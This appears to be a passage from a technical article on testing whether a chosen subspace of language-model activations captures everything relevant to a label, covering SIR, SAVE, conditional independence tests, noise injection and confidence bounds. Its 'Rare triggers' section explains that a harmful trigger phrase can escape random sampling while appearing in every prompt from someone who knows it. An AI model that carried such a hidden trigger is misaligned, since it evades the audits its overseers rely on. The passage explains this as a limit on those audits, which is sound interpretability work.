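Their definition uses Hermite polynomials. For one coordinate, the first three are x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, apart from scaling. For different coordinates one multiplies them, so $x_3x_4$ has degree 2 and $x_5x_6x_7$ has degree 3. Each polynomial is uncorrelated with all those of lower degree. The exponent comes from a step-by-step search:

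1. Start with no known directions. Find the lowest degree k at which the average of some Hermite polynomial of X changes with Y.
2. Add the directions revealed at that degree to the known subspace S.
3. Treat the projection onto S as part of the label, and look for the lowest degree that reveals something about the remaining directions.
4. Repeat until S contains every relevant direction.

In symbols, each step finds the smallest k for which

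$$E\big[h_k(X_{S^\perp}) \,\big|\, Y, X_S\big] \ne 0$$

where $h_k$ collects the degree-k polynomials, $X_S$ is the projection onto the known subspace and $X_{S^\perp}$ is the rest. Each step is a leap, and the generative leap exponent k* is the largest k that any leap requires.

SIR uses differences in means, which correspond to degree 1, and SAVE uses differences in variances and covariances, which correspond to degree 2. For the label that mixes $x_1$ with $x_3x_4$, the first leap has degree 1 and finds $x_1$. The second has degree 2 and finds $x_3$ and $x_4$, so k* is 2.

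Damian and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the number of samples needed for efficient estimation is

$$n \approx d^{\max(1,\,k^*/2)}$$

For d = 4,096, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Label | k* | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| A: sign of $x_1$ | 1 | 4,096 |
| B: whether $x_2^2$ exceeds its median | 2 | 4,096 |
| C: sign of $x_3x_4$ | 2 | 4,096 |
| D: sign of $x_5x_6x_7$ | 3 | 262,000 |
| Sign of a product of six coordinates | 6 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

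Storing 7 × 10¹⁰ activations at 16-bit precision would take about 560 terabytes.

Their algorithm reaches this rate by comparing pairs of activations. For label D, it computes all products of three coordinates for each activation and arranges them in a matrix. It then multiplies the two matrices for each pair of activations and weights the result by how similar their labels are. The leading eigenvectors of the average over pairs estimate the relevant directions. The average must leave out the pairing of each activation with itself, because those terms are mostly noise. With them, label D would need about $d^{5/3}$ samples, or a million. The guarantee for kernel regression on binary data would require more than $d^3$ samples, far more than either figure.

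The matching lower bound applies to low-degree polynomial tests. These compute a polynomial of the data, of degree up to about (log d)², and use its value to decide whether a hidden subspace exists. No such test works with substantially fewer than $d^{k^*/2}$ samples. Many researchers take this as strong evidence that no fast, noise-tolerant algorithm would work either, but it isn't a proof. An exhaustive search over subspaces would need only on the order of d samples, even for the product of six signs, but it would take far too long to run in 4,096 dimensions.

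### How typical hard labels are

High exponents require very exact cancellation. Damian and colleagues show that k* is at most 2 for all polynomials, for intersections of half-spaces, and for ReLU networks of any depth that depend on a fixed number of projections. They also prove that applying almost any linear transformation to the relevant projections reduces k* to 2 or less.

Label D shows why. Suppose the second and third of its three factors have a correlation of 0.1 instead of being independent. The class means along the first factor are then about 0.05 and −0.05, so even a linear probe can detect that factor. Once it is known, the other two can be found from their covariance, and k* drops from 3 to 2.

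But a lower exponent doesn't always mean less data. SIR's eigenvalue in this example is only 0.0026, and it takes about 1.6 million activations to get its direction within 45 degrees of the right one. That is six times the 262,000 in the table, which leaves out an unknown constant. Damian and colleagues warn that these constants can grow exponentially with the number of relevant directions. Their example adds the sign of a product of r coordinates to the sum of the squares of all but one of them. The squares quickly reveal the subspace of those r − 1 coordinates but not the individual axes, which the next step needs.

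The accuracy one wants also matters. To bring the error in the subspace down to ε, their algorithm needs a constant times

$$\frac{d^{k^*/2}}{\varepsilon} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For label D and ε = 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees, this is 3 million before the constant.

If activations effectively varied in only 50 directions, the formula $d^{k^*/2}$ would give about 350 samples for label D and 125,000 for the product of six signs. As with the kernel regression theorem, nobody has proved that the effective number of directions can be substituted for $d$.

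## Whether missed directions can be ruled out

Suppose a researcher applies SAVE to 10,000 activations, keeps five directions and wants to conclude that no other direction matters. The conclusion follows if five premises hold:

1. The central subspace exists.
2. SAVE is exhaustive here, so with unlimited data it would recover the whole central subspace.
3. The structural dimension is five.
4. 10,000 activations are enough to bring the estimate close to the right subspace.
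5. The activations cover the cases of interest.

The data can't establish the first premise, but adding Gaussian noise to the activations guarantees it for the noisy ones.

Exhaustiveness is harder to establish, because it depends on directions that the method may have missed. For label D, the sign of $x_5x_6x_7$, SAVE's true eigenvalues are all zero, as they would be if the label were a coin toss. Another method can disprove exhaustiveness by finding a further direction, but it can't confirm exhaustiveness. Glaws and colleagues suggest that functions that mislead SIR and SAVE may be pathological cases, but add that nobody can quantify this without a mathematical description of the problems that arise in practice.

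Tests for the number of dimensions have the same weakness, since they estimate the rank of the method's own matrix. Failing to reject five dimensions also means only that the test found no evidence of a sixth. The required sample size depends on unknown constants and on the generative leap exponent, which is a property of the unknown label.

A researcher can partly check exhaustiveness, dimension and sample size together by planting a signal. They pick a few directions in the real activations, define an artificial label of type C or D from them, and run SAVE again on the same number of activations. If SAVE misses the planted directions, it could have missed real ones of the same kind. Finding them supports the premises only for signals of that kind and strength. No calculation on the sample can show whether the activations cover the cases of interest, because that depends on how the researcher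 chose the prompts.

### Testing the discarded part

The researcher could also skip most of these premises and test the conclusion itself. Let U be the activation's scores on the kept directions and W its scores on the perpendicular ones. The kept subspace is sufficient exactly when

$$Y \perp W \mid U$$

and it doesn't matter which method found it.

This would be easy to test if U took only a few values. One could group the activations by U, shuffle the labels within each group, and see whether W predicts the real labels better than the shuffled ones. But if U is continuous, no two activations share a value, so each group has only one member and shuffling changes nothing.

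*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proposes a regression-based test of whether Y and W are independent given a continuous U. One predicts Y and a coordinate of W separately from U, then averages the product of the two prediction errors. Under conditional independence, the expected value of this product is zero. The test is approximately valid if both regressions are accurate enough. The main requirement is that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n.

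The average can also be zero when W matters. Label C is an example. It is the sign of $x_3x_4$, coded as 1 and −1. If the researcher has kept only $x_3$, the best prediction of both Y and $x_4$ from $x_3$ is zero, and the average of $Yx_4$ is also zero, so the test doesn't detect $x_4$. Weighting each product by the sign of $x_3$ makes the average equal to that of $|x_4|$, which is 0.798, and the test then detects $x_4$. But the researcher has to choose the weights without knowing how Y depends on W.

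### No test works for every distribution

A test's level is a ceiling on its false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports a missed direction when there is none. Its power is the probability that it reports a direction that really was missed. Shah and Peters proved that, for continuous U, no test can combine a universal guarantee on the first with any useful amount of the second. Suppose a test has a false-alarm rate of at most α for every distribution in which $Y \perp W \mid U$. Then

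$$P(\text{the test reports a missed direction}) \le \alpha$$

for every other distribution as well, at any sample size. A 5% test with this guarantee is no more use than a random number generator that reports a missed direction 5% of the time without looking at the data.

The proof encodes the label in a digit too small to change the test's results much. Suppose a test detects that W matters to a yes/no label. We then replace the thirtieth decimal digit of one kept score with a random even digit if the label is yes and a random odd digit if it is no. This moves the score by less than $10^{-29}$, so the test should give almost the same results as before. But U now determines the label, so W adds nothing, and every report of a missed direction is a false alarm. A test with a high detection rate on the original data therefore has a high false-alarm rate on the altered data.

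A test could inspect the thirtieth decimal place, but one could then hide the label in a later one. Shah and Peters consider many hiding places and show that any given test misses the label in at least one of them.

The problem remains even if the label is binary. Shah and Peters note that their proof requires only U to be continuous, so W and Y can be discrete.

Rounding makes U discrete, but this helps only if its values repeat. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) prove a version of the theorem in which the limit on power depends on how often values repeat. Suppose the researcher keeps eight scores, each with 1,000 distinguishable values, and all $10^{24}$ combinations are equally likely. If a 5% test is valid for every discrete U, its power on 10,000 activations is then at most about 6%, no matter what the eight scores missed.

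Most tests used in practice have a weaker guarantee. For each distribution without a missed direction, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to α or below, but there is no limit on how much data that takes. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that for any test with this guarantee, there are missed directions that it detects barely more often than α, even with unlimited data. Arguments published in 2011 and 2012 had implied that such a test could eventually detect every missed direction, but both contained errors. Sutherland's theorem covers the choice of which coordinates of X to keep. It assumes that Y has a density, so it applies to numerical scores but not directly to yes/no labels.

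Sutherland also shows that, under the weaker guarantee, one can choose a threshold for the strength of the dependence and build a test that eventually detects everything above it. Lowering the threshold towards zero as data accumulate would catch weaker dependence too, but it would break the guarantee on false alarms.

In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) doubt that hidden digits, which are an artificial device, explain why popular tests fail on ordinary data. They traced the false alarms of a widely used kernel test to errors in estimating how W and Y vary with U. If the estimates overlook part of U's effect, the leftover variation in Y and W is correlated, and the test falsely indicates a missed direction. Choosing the kernel to make the test more sensitive also tended to produce more false alarms.

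### Smoothness and monotonicity

Kim and colleagues restore testability by assuming that the distributions of W and Y change only gradually with U. One can then divide U into small bins and shuffle the labels within each bin, as if all its members had the same U. Under their most favourable smoothness condition, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha + C\sqrt{n}\,L^2h^2$$

where h is the width of the bins, L limits how fast the distributions change, and C is a constant.

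The bin width therefore has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 activations. If the researcher keeps one score that ranges from 0 to 1, bins of that width contain about 1,000 activations each. With four such scores, the 10,000 bins contain one activation each on average, so there is almost nothing to shuffle within them.

A sharp threshold violates the smoothness assumption. Let u and v again be Gaussian with covariance 0.8, let Y be the sign of u, and suppose the researcher correctly keeps u. In a bin from −0.05 to 0.05, activations labelled yes have larger values of u, and so their values of v are about 0.04 larger on average. This difference is smaller than the sampling error with 10,000 activations. With a million, it is almost seven times the sampling error, and the test wrongly identifies v as a missed direction unless the bins are much narrower.

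*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that one of the two distributions changes gradually. It also proves that this assumption is testable. With enough data, a test will detect a violation, but passing at a given sample size doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

A monotonicity assumption may suit linear probes better. In *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026) assume that larger values of U never make large values of the outcome less likely. For a probe, this means the probability of a yes never falls as the score rises. The assumption allows sharp thresholds and involves no bin width.

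The test looks for pairs of activations in which the lower-scoring one is a yes and the higher-scoring one is a no. Without seeing the labels, the researcher forms pairs in which the discarded part suggests a yes for the lower-scoring activation and a no for the higher-scoring one. If the discarded part is irrelevant, the higher-scoring activation should be the yes in at least half of the pairs with exactly one yes. The test swaps labels at random within pairs to measure how surprising the observed pattern is. Its false-alarm rate is at most the significance level α at every sample size.

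The earlier label follows the sign of $x_1$ three times in four and the sign of $x_3x_4$ otherwise. Suppose the probe reads only $x_1$, and we pair activations whose $x_1$ has the same sign so that $x_3x_4$ is positive in the lower-scoring one and negative in the other. In a quarter of the pairs, only one activation is a yes, and it is always the lower-scoring one, contrary to the probe's ranking. With 100 pairs, this happens in about 25, and the chance of such a result under random swaps within pairs is about 1 in 30 million.

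But to choose these pairs, the researcher must already suspect that $x_3x_4$ matters, perhaps because a nonlinear predictor trained on other data used it. The assumption also doesn't fit every kept subspace. Under label C, a larger $x_3$ makes a yes more likely when $x_4$ is positive and less likely when $x_4$ is negative.

### The conditional randomisation test

A third option is to know the distribution of W given U. Candès, Fan and colleagues use this knowledge in the conditional randomisation test, which they introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2016):

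1. Choose a statistic that measures how much W helps to predict Y, such as the accuracy of a predictor trained on other data.
2. Compute it on the real data.
3. Replace every W with a new random draw from its known distribution given U, leave U and Y unchanged, and compute the statistic again.
4. Repeat this K times. The p-value is one plus the number of redraws that did at least as well as the real data, divided by K + 1.

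If Y is independent of W given U, then W has the same distribution given U and Y as it has given U alone. The real W then has the same distribution as the other draws, so its statistic doesn't tend to be more extreme than theirs. The test is valid at every sample size, for any statistic and however Y depends on U.

For the mixed label with $x_1$ kept, the best predictor that also uses $x_3$ and $x_4$ has a mean squared error of 0.094. After a redraw, its use of $x_3x_4$ only adds noise, and the error rises to 0.125. With 1,000 activations, almost no redraw would give an error as low as the real data does.

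The test's power depends on the predictor, as Katsevich and Ramdas show for a broad class of models in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X* (2020). A predictor that hasn't learned to use $x_5x_6x_7$ gives the test no power to detect label D, so the result can be negative even when directions were missed.

The larger problem is that nobody knows the distribution of a language model's activations. *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (2022) notes that practitioners usually fit the distribution to the same data they test and then treat it as known. With 4,096 coordinates, they would have to estimate the distribution of thousands of discarded scores given a few kept ones, and an error in that estimate can look like a missed direction.

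### From detecting a miss to bounding it

Even a powerful test for missed directions doesn't certify that there are none, because a certificate has to limit the chance of declaring the subspace complete when it isn't.

No procedure can usefully rule out missed directions when sufficiency must be exact. Suppose nothing was missed in one case, and a second case is identical except that the labels of one activation in a billion depend on W. A sample of 10,000 from the second case would include such an activation only about once in 100,000 tries, so the procedure can't tell the two cases apart. If it wrongly certifies that nothing was missed in the second case at most 5% of the time, it also certifies the first case at most about 5% of the time. This holds even if the distribution of X is known.

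One can still ask whether the missed part is small. Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, measure it by how much the best possible squared error would fall if a predictor could see W as well as U:

$$\mathcal{I}^2 = E\big[(Y - E(Y \mid U))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - E(Y \mid U, W))^2\big]$$

If the distribution of W given U is known, the method turns any predictor into a lower bound on this quantity. A bad predictor makes the bound weaker, but the probability that the bound is false still stays within the chosen error rate.

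The squared error, on new data, of any predictor of Y that uses only the kept scores is also an upper bound on how much the rest of the activation could reduce that error. This bound requires no knowledge of the distribution and applies whatever method found the subspace. If the kept scores predict the behaviour almost perfectly, other directions can add almost nothing.

The bound is loose when Y is noisy. For the mixed label with $x_1$ kept, the missing directions would reduce the squared error by 0.016, but the upper bound is 0.109 because it also includes the noise. Zhang and Janson prove that no generally valid upper bound can do better, even if the distribution of X is known, because a finite sample can't distinguish random noise from a function of W that oscillates very fast. A tighter bound requires assuming some structure, such as smoothness, or studying an outcome without noise.

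Logit differences are such an outcome, provided X includes the activations at all token positions, but human judgements of whether a response is harmful usually aren't.

### Adding known noise to activations

Experimenters don't know the distribution of natural activations, but they can create activations with a known distribution. They take the activation x that a prompt produces, add Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, and let the model finish its computation. The parts of the noise inside and outside the kept subspace are independent, so the distribution of W given U is known exactly. The hidden-digit argument no longer applies, because it depends on a distribution in which U's digits carry information about W or Y.

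*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) tests which inputs matter to a trained model by redrawing the tested inputs from their distribution given the others. Applying the conditional randomisation test to noised activations extrapolates from such work, and no published study seems to have tried it.

For a deterministic output, an even more direct test is to keep U, redraw the noise in W, and run the remaining layers again. If the output changes by more than rounding error, the kept subspace is not sufficient. The test needs no trained predictor and works for label D. If the researcher has kept $x_5$ and $x_6$ but not $x_7$, and the noise is centred on zero, about half of all redraws change the answer.

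The same runs can be used to estimate the variance that the kept subspace U doesn't explain, which equals half the average squared difference between two outputs with the same U and independent draws of W. For the earlier function $2x_1 + 0.5x_3x_4$ with only $x_1$ kept, this variance is exactly 0.25, half the Poincaré bound. If the outcome is bounded, like the probability of an answer, one can also compute a valid upper confidence limit on the variance. The outcome must be bounded because the sample could otherwise miss a rare but enormous effect.

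Adding noise to the activations is the strongest way around the impossibility theorem, but the result applies to the noised activations and not the natural ones. Suppose an activation's coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise is then a tenth as long as the whole activation, but it moves the activation by only about 0.1 along any single direction. Activations from real prompts may differ by far more than that along the directions that matter, and the noise may never push an activation across a threshold that real prompts cross.

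Larger noise produces activations that no prompt would. Dormant directions, which real inputs never use, would then wrongly count as relevant.

The noise test also fails for labels that come from outside the model. For a fixed prompt, such as "The city of Paris is in France", the truth label stays the same whatever noise is added inside the model, so every subspace passes, including the zero subspace. The test can therefore check whether discarded directions drive the model's output, but not whether they would help to predict an external fact.

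### Rare triggers

All these guarantees are averages over the sampled activations, and an average can hide a direction that matters only on a few prompts. Suppose a model shows no instance of some behaviour on 10,000 randomly drawn prompts. If its true frequency is p, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

If the behaviour occurs on none of 10,000 independently drawn prompts, then with 95% confidence it occurs on at most about 0.03% of such prompts. For n prompts the limit is about 3/n. Likewise, if 10,000 independent redraws of W never change the answer, then with the same confidence at most about 0.03% of redraws would.

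A frequency of 0.03% may still matter, since it would mean 30,000 instances a day in a service that handles 100 million prompts daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million prompts without an instance. The calculation assumes that the researcher recognises every instance. If the researcher recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

Such a behaviour has little effect on measures of explained variance. For an outcome coded as 0 or 1, omitting a direction that changes the answer on 0.03% of prompts increases the mean squared error by at most 0.0003, even if that direction completely determines the answer on those prompts.

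The limit covers only prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. A phrase that triggers harmful behaviour might appear once in a billion ordinary prompts but in every prompt from someone who knows it. Zhang and Janson describe how to transfer their bounds to another population by giving more weight to cases that are more common there. This requires that Y depends on X in the same way in both populations and that the sample contains the relevant cases, so it cannot work for a phrase that never occurred in the sample.

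### Which claims each method can support

The table lists what each method needs to support three claims of increasing strength. All entries also assume enough data and apply only to the distribution the data came from. "Low error on new data" means a predictor using only the kept scores leaves little for other directions to explain.

| Method | Some relevant directions found | Most of the variance explained | All directions found |
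|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe without a penalty | linearity condition | low error on new data | linearity condition, one direction is enough, and class means differ |
| SIR | linearity condition | low error on new data | linearity condition, and slice means reveal every direction |
| SAVE, directional regression | linearity and constant-variance conditions | low error on new data | both conditions, and slice means and covariances reveal every direction |
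| MAVE, kernel dimension reduction | smoothness, and the search succeeds | low error on new data | the same, with the right number of dimensions; for MAVE, only directions that affect the mean of Y |
| Recursive feature machine | a theorem covers only the first round, on idealised data | low error on new data | the same theorem, if the low-degree part of Y depends on every direction |
| The model's own gradients | differentiable output | small remaining eigenvalues, for Gaussian activations | smooth output, activations that fill a convex region, and remaining eigenvalues of exactly zero |
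| Distributed alignment search | only directions that can drive the output, perhaps dormant ones | swaps nearly always give the source's output | swaps always give the source's output; some kept directions may be unnecessary |
| Redrawing noise in the discarded part | not a search method, but one changed output proves that something was missed | small average change, for bounded outputs and noised activations | cannot show this; it can only limit how often redraws change the output |
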